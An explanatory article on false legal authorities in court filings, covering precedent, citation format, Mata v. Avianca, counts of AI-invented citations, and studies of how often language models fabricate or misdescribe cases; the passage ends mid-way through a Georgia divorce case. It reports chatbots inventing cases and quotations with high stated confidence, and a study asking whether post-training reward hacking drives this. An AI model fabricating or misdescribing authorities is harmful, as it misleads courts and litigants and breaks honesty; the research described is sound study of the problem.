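# Protecting Case Law from Fabricated and Misdescribed Authorities

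## What precedent is and what a citation does

Precedent is the rule that courts follow earlier decisions on the same legal question. Lawyers also call it *stare decisis*, short for a Latin phrase about standing by past decisions. Common-law countries, including the United States, England, Canada and Australia, rely on it. Judges in these countries made much of the law case by case, and it appears in no statute, so anyone who wants to know it has to read their decisions. Legal arguments there therefore cite many authorities, which are decisions, statutes and other legal sources used to support a point.

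Since 2023, judges have repeatedly found false authorities in the documents before them. An AI chatbot can produce a citation to a decision that no court ever issued, complete with parties, page numbers and quotations. Lawyers, people without lawyers and occasionally judges have copied such citations into court documents. A fabricated authority is a cited decision that does not exist. A misdescribed authority is a real decision that the writer misquotes or cites for something it does not hold. The term "false authority" covers both.

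### Which decisions a court must follow

The federal courts of the United States have three levels. A lawsuit normally begins in one of 94 district courts, before a single judge. The loser can appeal to one of 13 courts of appeals, most of which cover a group of states. The Second Circuit, for example, covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The Supreme Court is the highest court and chooses nearly all the cases it hears. Each state also has its own hierarchy of courts, usually with a similar structure.

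A higher court's decisions bind the courts below it. A judge must follow a binding decision even if they think it wrong, but may follow a persuasive decision if its reasoning convinces them. On a point of federal law, a district judge in Manhattan must follow the Second Circuit's holdings but need not follow those of the Eleventh Circuit in Atlanta. State and federal courts are parallel systems, so which decisions bind a judge also depends on whether the question is one of state or federal law. A federal judge applying New York law follows New York's highest court, while a New York judge applying federal law follows the U.S. Supreme Court.

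Lower courts follow higher ones partly because a higher court can reverse them, and partly because nobody could plan a business or settle a dispute if the law changed from one courtroom to the next. Only the second reason applies to a court's own past decisions, and the duty to follow those is looser. The U.S. Supreme Court overrules its own decisions when it sees a special justification. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting in *Burnet v. Coronado Oil & Gas Co.* in 1932, thought it usually mattered more that a rule "be settled than that it be settled right", since a legislature can repair a bad rule. He made an exception for constitutional rulings, which a legislature in practice cannot repair. The U.S. courts of appeals follow their own decisions more strictly. Panels of three judges hear most appeals, and each panel follows earlier panels' decisions until the full court or the Supreme Court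 changes them. The English Court of Appeal also follows its own decisions, with a few exceptions, including one for decisions made *per incuriam*, in ignorance of a governing statute or precedent.

Only a decision's holding, the part of the reasoning that the outcome depends on, can be binding. In *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the Warsaw Convention, an older treaty on airline liability, gave a plaintiff no damages for the lost companionship of a dead relative. If the justices had also commented on what happens when an airline goes bankrupt, that comment would have been *dictum*, which later judges may quote or ignore. The limits of a holding are often disputed. A judge who dislikes a precedent can read its holding narrowly, or can distinguish it by finding that the facts differ enough for the rule not to apply.

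Most trial rulings bind only the parties. Other judges, even those on the same court, do not have to follow a district judge's opinion. The courts of appeals mark many of their decisions "unpublished" to show that the judges do not intend them as precedent. Both kinds of decision appear in research databases, and lawyers often cite them for their persuasive value. If a trial judge accepts a false authority, the mistake can therefore influence later courts even though it does not bind them.

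Courts in civil-law countries, including France, Germany and most of continental Europe and Latin America, start from legislative codes instead. A single judgment there is generally not binding. In the French tradition, a long and consistent line of judgments, called *jurisprudence constante*, carries great weight, and lower courts in practice follow the highest court. French judgments are terse, often little more than the relevant articles of the code and a result, while German courts write at length and cite earlier cases freely. Some places, including Louisiana, Quebec and Scotland, mix the two systems. An invented judgment matters less in a civil-law argument, because the argument still has to begin with the code.

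### One citation, taken apart

In a common-law court a citation replaces a good deal of argument. A lawyer who can point to a binding decision does not need to convince the judge that the rule is sensible, only that the court above has adopted it. The judge, for this to work, has to be able to find the decision and read it. The conventions of citation exist for that purpose, and they look like code until someone takes one apart. This example rewords a sentence from a blog post by three Princeton researchers, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*:

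> To fabricate or misrepresent citations is "an abuse of the adversary system". *Mata v. Avianca*, 678 F.Supp.3d 443, 461 (S.D.N.Y. 2023)

| Part | In the example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Case name | *Mata v. Avianca* | See who was fighting: Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca |
| Reporter, volume and first page | 678 F.Supp.3d 443 | Open volume 678 of the *Federal Supplement*, third series, at page 443 |
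| Pincite | 461 | Turn to the exact page that supports the point |
| Court and year | S.D.N.Y. 2023 | Work out the decision's force: a federal trial court in New York, so persuasive only |
| Quotation | "an abuse of the adversary system" | Compare it with the page, word for word |
| Proposition | Fabricating or misrepresenting citations is such an abuse | Read the passage and judge whether it supports that |

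A reporter is a series of volumes in which a publisher prints court decisions. The *Federal Supplement* contains district court rulings, and the *Federal Reporter* (F.3d, now F.4th) contains rulings from the courts of appeals. Many rulings are never printed in a reporter, so lawyers cite them by the serial numbers of the two big subscription services, Westlaw and Lexis, as in "2025 WL 574234". Some courts assign their decisions a neutral citation, a number that doesn't depend on any publisher.

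The citation in the last row of the table takes the most work to check. P. Kevin Castel, the judge in *Mata*, applied the phrase in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) to people who try to win by relying on fake opinions. The researchers' sentence also covers misrepresenting what a citation contains. The order supports that part less well, because Castel also repeated an appeals court's warning that "merely incorrect legal statements" do not call for sanctions under the rule he was applying. The citation slightly overstates the order's support, as many citations in good briefs do, though no one would call it false. A reader can discover the overstatement only by reading the decision carefully.

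Castel took the phrase from a 2000 Second Circuit decision, which took it from a 1990 one. After *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (S.D.N.Y. 2023), the Second Circuit quoted him in *Park v. Kim* (2024), and a California appeals court quoted him in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025). Neither court was bound by his decision, but the California court found the words persuasive. The Second Circuit is directly above Castel's court, so whatever counts as the holding of *Park v. Kim* now binds him. Not all later citations of *Mata* are approving, and Westlaw's copy carries a yellow flag because a federal court in Wyoming distinguished the case in February 2025. The flag comes from KeyCite, a citator, which is a service that lists the later decisions citing a case and marks those that undermine it.

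### *Mata v. Avianca*

Mata's complaint was that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because it was filed after the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, the treaty that now governs international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that limit. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he took for "a super search engine". He asked it to argue the point, then to supply case law, and it generated names, numbers and summaries of decisions that no court had issued. Peter LoDuca, a colleague with the right to practise in that court, signed the filing on 1 March without reading any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could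 not find most of them. Castel could not find them either and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They filed excerpts, which ChatGPT had also written. Schwartz did not admit until 25 May that the material came from ChatGPT. On 22 June, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on the two men and their firm over six invented opinions. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on one of the opinions. He found bad faith, much of it in what the lawyers did after the warnings, and wrote that "the record now would look quite different" if they had owned up in March.

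*Mata* is the best-known case involving fabricated citations. In UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a law librarian recalls spending a night of a beach holiday repeatedly refreshing Westlaw and Lexis because of it. But *Mata* was not the first. According to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), the court in *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association* had dealt with fake citations from a self-represented litigant eight days earlier. Made-up citations also existed before chatbots, though they were rare. A federal court in Puerto Rico discussed one in 2009.

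### Five kinds of false citation

*Who Checks the Citations?*, by the Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), sorts the errors that courts have described in real filings into five kinds, each of which falls under one of the two broader terms.

| Kind | What is wrong | Example from a filing | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | No decision matches the citation | In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave* (Nevada, 2025), a self-represented plaintiff cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" | Fabricated |
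| Name mismatch | The number leads to a different case from the named one | In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* (Pennsylvania, 2025), a lawyer cited a "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs." at a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Fabricated |
| Wrong pincite | The case is right but the page does not support the point | In *SASC v. School Supply Connection* (Ohio, 2024), a lawyer gave no pincite | Misdescribed |
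| Misquotation | The words in quotation marks are not in the case | In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive* (Colorado, 2025), the plaintiff attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* a line about courts' power "to police themselves" that it does not contain | Misdescribed |
| Misrepresented content | The case does not support the point | In *Jakes v. Youngblood* (Pennsylvania, 2025), the defendant's lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about pleading defamation that is not in it | Misdescribed |

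These categories are imprecise. A name mismatch counts as a fabrication because no decision matches the citation as written, but a person can produce one with a typo. Liu and colleagues found a brief written before chatbots that placed a real case in volume 216 of the *Federal Reporter* instead of volume 276. The pincite example involves a missing page number rather than a wrong one, and the court in that case warned that it would disregard citations without page numbers. A wrong pincite is the mildest kind of misdescription, since the case may hold exactly what the writer claims a few pages later.

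The wrong in misquotation can be harder to see, because the false words may express something true. *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991) is a leading Supreme Court decision on a court's inherent power to punish bad faith, which was the subject of the invented quotation. But a judge who trusts the quotation marks will take the wording as the Supreme Court's own, and the exact wording of a rule can decide a case.

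Several kinds of false citation can appear in one document. The best example is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, the fake opinion at the centre of *Mata*. Castel looked up the citations inside it and attached the whole text to his order, so it is now part of a genuine court record. One case it cites, "Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.", does not exist, and the page cited for it belongs to *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*. The opinion also quotes a real Supreme Court decision, *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, but the quoted language does not appear there. It cites *In re Rimstat* on how bankruptcy halts other lawsuits, but that real decision is about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct. It cites "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines" as an Eleventh Circuit decision in volume 516 of the *Federal Reporter*, but the real *Zicherman* is a Supreme Court decision in volume 516 of that court's reports.

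Fabricated and misdescribed authorities also take different work to check. Liu and colleagues point out in their blog post that a database lookup is enough to expose a non-existent case or a name mismatch, while the other three kinds of error require the text of the opinion. To detect misrepresented content, someone also has to understand the opinion.

In an error outside these five, a lawyer cites a real decision and describes it accurately but fails to notice that a higher court has since overturned it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists this separately as "bad law" and cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

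### How many cases there are

The usual source for numbers is a public database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, data scientist and researcher at HEC Paris, began in April 2025. eDiscovery Today counted 149 entries that June, and Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gave 712 in December. Charlotin's page listed 1,522 at the end of May 2026, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) put the total at 2,334 on 23 November.

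About two thirds of the entries are American. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October and found that 1,492 of its 2,184 entries were from the United States. Of those, 885 involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is strong partly because court information is easier to get there, so the American share partly reflects open records.

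Each entry is a decision in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI in more than passing and found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. As an exception, Charlotin includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call. Many entries record a warning or no penalty, and Vaquill AI found a professional sanction marked on only 116 of the 587 American entries involving a lawyer. Charlotin's labels roughly match the two broad terms, with "fabricated" under the first and "false quotes" and "misrepresented" under the second. Many entries carry more than one label.

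The quarterly count has fallen through 2026. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Some of the fall is due to delay. These figures add up to 1,390, but the total grew by about 1,620 after the December count, so a couple of hundred older decisions must have reached Charlotin late, and the counts for recent quarters will presumably rise too. Late additions on that scale could bring the fourth quarter back to the pace of the first, so it is too early to tell how much of the fall is real. Charlotin largely attributes it to better models and tools. But the figures count only decisions in which a judge caught something, and fabricated cases are the easiest to catch. The count would also fall if chatbots now invented fewer cases but misdescribed real ones as often as before.

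Charlotin thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered". The database lists 1,492 American decisions over more than three years, state courts included, which is small beside the 633,000 civil cases that Liu and colleagues, citing federal caseload statistics, report were pending in 2025. But nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written citations, so the rate can't be calculated. The database leaves out filings that no one checked, disputes that settled before a judge wrote anything, and false citations that a judge passed over without comment. It also misses, almost by definition, false authority that the judge believed, unless somebody notices afterwards. This happened in *H. C. v. Contreras*, an entry of 28 May 2026, in which a California appeals court reversed the judgment and the party using AI is listed as "Lawyer, Judge".

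## How language models produce false authorities, and how often

Charlotin's database counts the false authorities that judges notice. Researchers measure how often models generate them by giving a model a legal task and looking up whatever it cites. The error rates they report range from about 1% to over 70%. Much of that spread comes from the choice of model, the country whose law they asked about, whether the model could search, and whether a real case with the wrong holding counted as an error.

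### Why a model invents a citation

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, builds text one short piece at a time. It calculates how probable each possible next piece is given the text so far, picks one of the likelier ones, and repeats. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model to improve its predictions of a huge collection of real text. A model without a search tool has no list of cases to consult.

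Liu and colleagues give this example of a false citation from the tests they ran on ChatGPT models:

> *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)

Almost every part of the citation is a good prediction. Many real decisions have that name, and American briefs nearly always follow a case name with a volume, a reporter and a page. Volume 995 contains Second Circuit decisions from 1993, and 352–53 is a sensible pincite for a case that starts at 348. But the model could not infer from patterns that the case printed on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, an asbestos case. Its training text contains the form of a citation millions of times, but the link between a particular name and page perhaps only a handful of times. The model therefore almost always gets the form right, but gets the link right mainly when the case is famous.

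Tests on legislation show that language models cite widely discussed laws more accurately. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three freely available models which article of a data-protection law governs a given matter. The models gave a wrong article in 0–6% of answers about the European Union's GDPR, which is discussed widely online. For the equivalent Saudi law, they did so in 60–77% of answers, whether the question was in Arabic or English. Of the wrong article numbers, 40% were within three of the right one. Usage limits stopped the study at 372 of 720 planned answers, but the gap is far too wide for the small sample to explain.

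Court decisions are harder for a model to cite accurately than legislation, since there are many more of them and most appear rarely in the training text. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 66.9% of the precedents in the models' answers were false or misquoted, compared with 14.8% of the references to legislation.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation for why models guess instead of admitting that they don't know, and Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) applies it to legal research. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits doubt. Developers use such scores to train and select models. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found that models guess most often about things that appear only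 rarely in their training text. Models often declined to answer questions about artworks and research papers that the researchers had made up, but were more likely to answer wrongly about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that even a little training text on a subject encourages a guess because it gives the guess some chance of being right. Most case law is similarly obscure, with little training text about any one case.

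Readers cannot rely on a model's tone to tell whether a citation is fabricated. Alrajeh had the models rate their own confidence, and they rated 91% of their fabricated citations at 0.8 or higher out of 1.

### Citing from memory

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models without search tools on material from 1,000 real American court opinions. In one task, the model received a research question based on an opinion and had to list the authorities the court cited there. In another, it received some of those authorities and had to supply the rest. The score combines the share of the model's citations that were on the court's list with the share of the court's list that the model found, on a scale from 0 to 100. No model reached 7 on either task. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.80 and 6.35. SaulLM-54B, a model trained specially on legal text, scored about 4 on both.

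Lawyers can often support a point with any of several decisions, but a real, relevant case counted as a miss if the court had cited a different one. A score of 7 therefore does not mean that 93% of the citations were fabricated. For 20 of the 21 models, at least 94% of the low-scoring answers still offered a specific case or citation instead of admitting doubt. This was partly because the instructions told the models to list the citations directly. When Chen and colleagues added a line inviting models to admit uncertainty, the models gave fewer confident, invented citations, but the citations that remained were no more accurate.

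Results outside the United States are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 1,042 questions to 15 recent models, again without search. Only about half of the legal provisions and rulings cited in the free-text answers were correct, and the rest were the wrong ones or did not exist.

### Does training reward citations that only look right?

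Developers first produce a base model, which only continues text. They then post-train it into a chatbot, first on examples of good answers and later with scores that reward some answers over others. If the people or programs giving the scores don't look up every source, which they may not, an answer with an invented citation would score as high as one with a real citation, and higher than one with none. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to track.

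*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested the idea with 900 questions, a third of them on American federal case law and the rest on science and medicine. A third of all the questions had no correct citation. Naboulsi registered the predictions and methods before running anything, which prevents a researcher from choosing an analysis to suit the results. The test covered three families of openly downloadable models, each at four stages from base model to finished chatbot.

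Changing only the prompt produced the clearest result. With a plain question, an estimated 34% of the post-trained models' answers contained at least one fabricated citation. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the figure rose to 74%. A prompt that asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources produced 45%, so length explains only part of the rise. The increase appeared in all three fields, including law. The base models' rate fell from 9% to under 1%, but they rarely cited anything, and when Naboulsi later added a fourth base model, that model's rate rose. These percentages are probably too high, because another language model did much of the checking and tended to label real citations as fabricated. More conservative scoring still showed a rise from 32% to 57%.

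A brief needs citations, so a lawyer drafting one with a chatbot will nearly always write the kind of prompt that produced the most fabrication.

It is less clear whether rewards are the cause. In support of the idea, Naboulsi built a simple program that scored answers only on surface features, such as formatting and the number of citations. It scored the finished chatbot's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs. Nearly all of that advantage came from the number of citations, and it vanished when both answers had the same number. A careless scorer would therefore have rewarded models for citing more, whether or not the citations were true.

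Fabrication did not rise fastest on questions about real but obscure works, although Naboulsi had predicted it would. Most of the increase also came in the first stage of post-training, when developers train models on example answers without a reward. The models may have learned to follow instructions, so they give two citations when asked for two. Naboulsi's own answer to whether the reward causes fabrication is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training and measures whether the fabrication rate changes with it. The study also covers only open models up to mid-size, so it shows little about the strongest commercial ones.

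### Eight generations of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues tested whether the problem is going away as models improve. They gave the same 92 prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The prompts asked for legal documents like those in which courts had found fake citations. The models generated over 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked every one in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions.

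Liu and colleagues found that early GPT-3.5 models got about 25% of their citations wrong. By mid-2024, the rate had fallen to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o, but it later rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase that is very unlikely to be due to chance. They counted only non-existent cases and name mismatches and did not check whether the real cases supported the point, so all of these rates are minimums.

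If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations from the mid-2024 model, which has a 1.23% error rate, would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one false citation, and a brief with twenty would have a 22% chance. At GPT-5.1's rate, the chances would be 49% and 74%. Real errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower these figures somewhat. Newer models also put more citations into each document, which raises the chance of a false one at a given error rate.

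Newer models also cite less famous cases. The decisions that GPT-3.5 cited were mostly landmarks, with a median of more than 500 later citations, while the median for one GPT-4o version was 105. A lesser-known decision can make for a better brief because it may fit the facts more closely, but it is harder to check. An experienced lawyer recognises a landmark and may remember what it held, but has to look up a decision that few courts have cited, possibly in a paid database, and until then can't tell it from an invented one.

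Citing obscure cases does not seem to explain why the error rate went back up, since the GPT-4o generation cited the least-known cases and had the lowest rate. A lower rate does not make checking less work, because every citation still has to be looked up. At 25%, about one citation in four is false, compared with about one in eighty at 1.23%. A reader who has found seventy good citations in a row is likely to stop checking.

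The experiment covers one company's models and ended a year ago, before any of the GPT-6 models came out. It is still the best evidence on the trend, because every generation tested got the same prompts.

### What a search tool changes

Legal research companies responded to *Mata* by connecting models to their databases. The program turns the user's question into a search, retrieves passages from decisions, and adds them to the text from which the model predicts its answer. Copying a real citation from that text is much easier for the model than producing one from memory. The search can still return the wrong decisions, especially when the answer depends on an exception or on which court ranks higher. The model can also add something from memory or misdescribe a retrieved decision.

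The best-known test of AI legal research tools is now mostly of historical interest. In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put legal research questions to three commercial products. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported error rates of 17% for Lexis+ AI and 33% for Westlaw's tool. These are not rates of invented cases, because an answer counted as an error if it was wrong or if its source did not support it. One product cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Lexis answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw 42%. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis, and a longer answer has more places to go wrong. An earlier study of chatbots without search had found false answers to between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of questions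 about federal cases, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026).

Both companies have changed their products since, and later tests do not replace those numbers. In October 2025 the testing company Vals compared products including Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, but according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), key companies stayed out and at least one participant did not want its results published. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), updated in August, grades research programs on how many required points their answers contain. The leader, Claude Opus 5, got everything right on 55.29% of tasks and earned 90.58% with partial credit. These scores show that most answers are nearly right but give little indication of how often programs invent cases. Thomson Reuters (2026), which owns Westlaw, now scores fabricated authorities separately from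 points attributed to the wrong source, using a benchmark it created.

Courts still see errors from AI tools with access to legal databases. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that in April 2026 the Sixth Circuit found mistakes in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. Demir mentions an October 2026 ruling about filings whose author admitted copying points from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that database access has not ended the problem.

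Fan and colleagues tested the same models with and without search. They held three-turn conversations and required a source for every factual claim. Many of the legal conversations started from questions that Magesh and colleagues had used. An automatic checker then opened the sources and failed any claim whose source was missing, was wrong, or did not support it.

| Model | Web search | Legal claims that failed | Research claims with a missing or wrong source | Research claims that their source did not support |
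|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Off | 33.5% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | On | 35.6% | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 44.8% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 33.0% | 7.0% | 29.5% |

On legal questions, search helped one model but not the other. Fan and colleagues measured missing or wrong sources separately from unsupported claims only for questions about research papers. There, search cut missing or wrong sources by at least three quarters but reduced unsupported claims much less. Part of that gap may be particular to research papers, because the models often could not open the PDFs. In law too, search probably does more to prevent missing or wrong sources than unsupported claims, because a model can use it to confirm that a case exists while using only a short extract of the opinion.

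### Real cases with the wrong holding

Misdescribed authorities have a different cause from fabricated ones. When a model writes a brief, the preceding text argues for one side, so the most probable words after a real case name are ones that help that side, whatever the court decided. In the Fifth Circuit's *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), a lawyer appealing sanctions used AI to draft a reply brief that cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as reversing sanctions. The court in *Lewis* had affirmed them. Neither a better memory for volume and page numbers nor a search confirming that *Lewis* exists would have prevented this error.

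*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that invented cases are the simplest failure, and that a legal claim is reliable only if the cited authority supports it for that court, at that date and at that stage of the lawsuit. By that standard, a model can misuse a decision that it describes accurately.

Demir's experiment tests part of this on models from late 2026. Each item is a passage from a real opinion that cites a case, with the description of the holding removed, and the model has to choose the missing holding from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right answer with a similar holding from another case, making "none of these" the correct choice. One passage cited *In re Bernal* on whether a court could order a fairer remedy after the fact. All six ordinary language models in the experiment chose the replacement, a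 holding about remedies from another case.

Over all such items, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly chose a holding 37.8% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 67.1%, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 81.1%, and GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, 85.6%. These are small, cheap models running with little or no reasoning, so stronger ones may do better, and answering multiple-choice questions differs from writing a brief. But lawyers often make similar requests. Mata's lawyer asked ChatGPT for decisions that held what his client needed, and the useful answer would have been that it had none.

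In *Fletcher*, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod wrote that the problem now often takes the form of "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases" instead of easily recognisable fake cases. The brief fitted that description, and checking only that the cited decisions exist would have revealed nothing wrong. The court listed 16 fabricated quotations, 15 attributed to court decisions and one to the opposing side's brief, along with five serious misrepresentations.

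The court gave no figures for the change, and the available numbers can't confirm it. Demir counts 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database in October 2026, or 42%, as involving a real authority that did not support the point. That count covers only one point in time, and many of those matters also involved invented cases. The share could also grow without any change in the models if judges and opponents who used to look only for missing cases began reading the real ones. The results on search make a shift plausible, since search removes invented sources faster than false descriptions. The rise in GPT-5.1's rate is some evidence against a shift, at least for models drafting from memory. Measuring the shift directly would require repeating the Princeton experiment with each new generation of models and reading every case they cite.

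## How a false authority gets into a court's decision

A false authority can change a case only if a court relies on it. Before that happens, four people normally have a chance to look it up: the lawyer who files it, the lawyer on the other side, the judge's law clerk and the judge.

### Who could have looked it up

The lawyer who files a document is responsible for everything in it, but may not have done the research. In *Mata*, Peter LoDuca signed what Steven Schwartz had written. In bigger cases, several lawyers, sometimes at different firms, work on one brief, and each can assume that somebody else has read the cited cases.

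The opposing lawyer has the strongest motive to check citations, and Avianca's lawyers were the first to report that they could not find the cases cited by Mata's lawyers. But this check needs an opponent with legal training, a database and a chance to reply. Charles Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, raised this point in an October 2025 speech, published in the committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*. Well-funded parties had exposed the errors he was discussing, and he feared that with a poor or self-represented litigant, "the truth may never have come to light".

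A law clerk in the United States is usually a recent law graduate who spends a year or two researching and drafting for a judge. Federal judges have several clerks, while many state trial judges share one or have none. Clerks check the parties' citations, but they also write first drafts of opinions. Nobody outside the judge's office reads these drafts before the court issues the opinion.

The judge is the remaining check. The federal district courts have 633,000 pending civil cases, more than 900 for each full judgeship, although retired and junior judges take a share. A judge with that many cases does not open every decision cited in every brief, and is more likely to open those that would decide the point or that sound surprising. An invented case that supports an unremarkable rule does neither, so it is the kind most likely to get through.

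### A brief the judge believes

Michael Wilner, a retired federal magistrate judge, nearly included invented authorities in a ruling in April 2025. He was serving as a special master, appointed by a court to handle part of a lawsuit. Jackie Lacey was suing State Farm, accusing the insurer of handling a claim in bad faith. Her lawyers wanted notes written by its claims staff, but State Farm withheld some as privileged, mainly citing attorney-client privilege. Wilner asked both sides for a short extra brief on part of the dispute.

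In two orders on file at the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), Wilner describes what happened next. He received Lacey's brief at about noon on 14 April. Her lawyers quoted a California appeals decision, *National Steel Products v. Superior Court*, for the rule that claims files are privileged only if a lawyer wrote or ordered them to help with legal advice. They also cited "Booth v. Allstate" for the rule that an insurer "cannot assert privilege to shield evidence of bad faith". Either would have helped Lacey a great deal, so Wilner looked them up on Westlaw. *National Steel* was real but did not contain the quotation. He could not find *Booth* by number or name.

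At around four o'clock he emailed the lawyers about the two citations. By six they had sent a version without the false quotation or *Booth*, and an associate explained that the references had been "inadvertently included". But the new version gave the wrong page number for a genuine quotation from *National Steel*. In place of *Booth*, it cited an Arizona Supreme Court decision to support a sentence about the attitude of "California courts". It also still contained about half a dozen AI errors that Wilner had not yet noticed.

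He found out where they came from only after he ordered the lawyers to explain under oath. Trent Copeland of Ellis George had used AI tools to produce an outline for the brief and had sent it to lawyers at a second firm, K&L Gates, who put the research into the brief. They did not know Copeland had used AI, and they did not ask. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way.

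State Farm's lawyers could not have caught the errors in time, because both sides submitted their briefs at the same time. Lacey's lawyers later argued from this that the false citations had not harmed State Farm, but Wilner gave the argument no weight. Because of the timing, he was the only person outside Lacey's team who would read the brief before he ruled on it. The false citations were probably easier to believe because they were not far wrong about the law itself. Wilner noticed this too, but called it a weak excuse.

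Wilner wrote that the authorities had persuaded him, "or at least intrigued" him, enough to look them up, and that he had almost included them in an order. He threw out Lacey's extra briefs and refused the documents she had asked for, so she lost the dispute through no fault of her own. He penalised no individual lawyer, but the two firms had to pay State Farm $31,100, of which $26,100 was for Wilner's fees in dealing with the episode and $5,000 was towards State Farm's legal costs.

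Wilner's spot check worked partly because the brief had so many false citations. If nine of 27 citations are false, a judge who checks three at random has a 72% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 11%. Judges don't choose at random, and Wilner checked the citations that mattered most. Still, a model that makes fewer mistakes per brief produces briefs that are more likely to pass this kind of check.

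### An order the winner writes

In many cases, one side's lawyer, usually the winner's, drafts the ruling as a proposed order, which the judge then edits or signs unchanged. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)*, the law professor Eugene Volokh describes this practice as common in many state courts.

Judges sign orders drafted by the winning lawyer mostly to save time. They may decide a dozen motions in a morning, often without a clerk, and the winning lawyer already knows the facts and has the arguments written out. Most such orders are routine and cite almost no authorities. Appeals courts criticise the practice in contested rulings but generally allow it. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court criticised trial judges who adopt a winner's findings of fact word for word, but still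 treated the findings as the judge's own.

A judge reads a brief as one side's argument and expects the other side to attack it. A proposed order may contain the same argument and citations, but the lawyer has written it in the judge's voice, and the judge has often decided how to rule before reading it. The losing lawyer may get a chance to object to the draft, but is more likely to be thinking about an appeal than about its citations.

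The Georgia Court of Appeals dealt with an order of this kind in June 2025, in the divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025). Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in April 2022 and notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, "by publication", which normally means a notice in a newspaper instead of papers delivered to her. The trial court granted the divorce that July. Shahid had moved to Texas, and in October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that Esaam had not tried hard enough to find her. His lawyer, Diana Lynch, answered with a filing that cited seven cases, none of which seem to exist. The trial judge refused Shahid's request in an order that named Lynch as its preparer and cited two of those seven cases.

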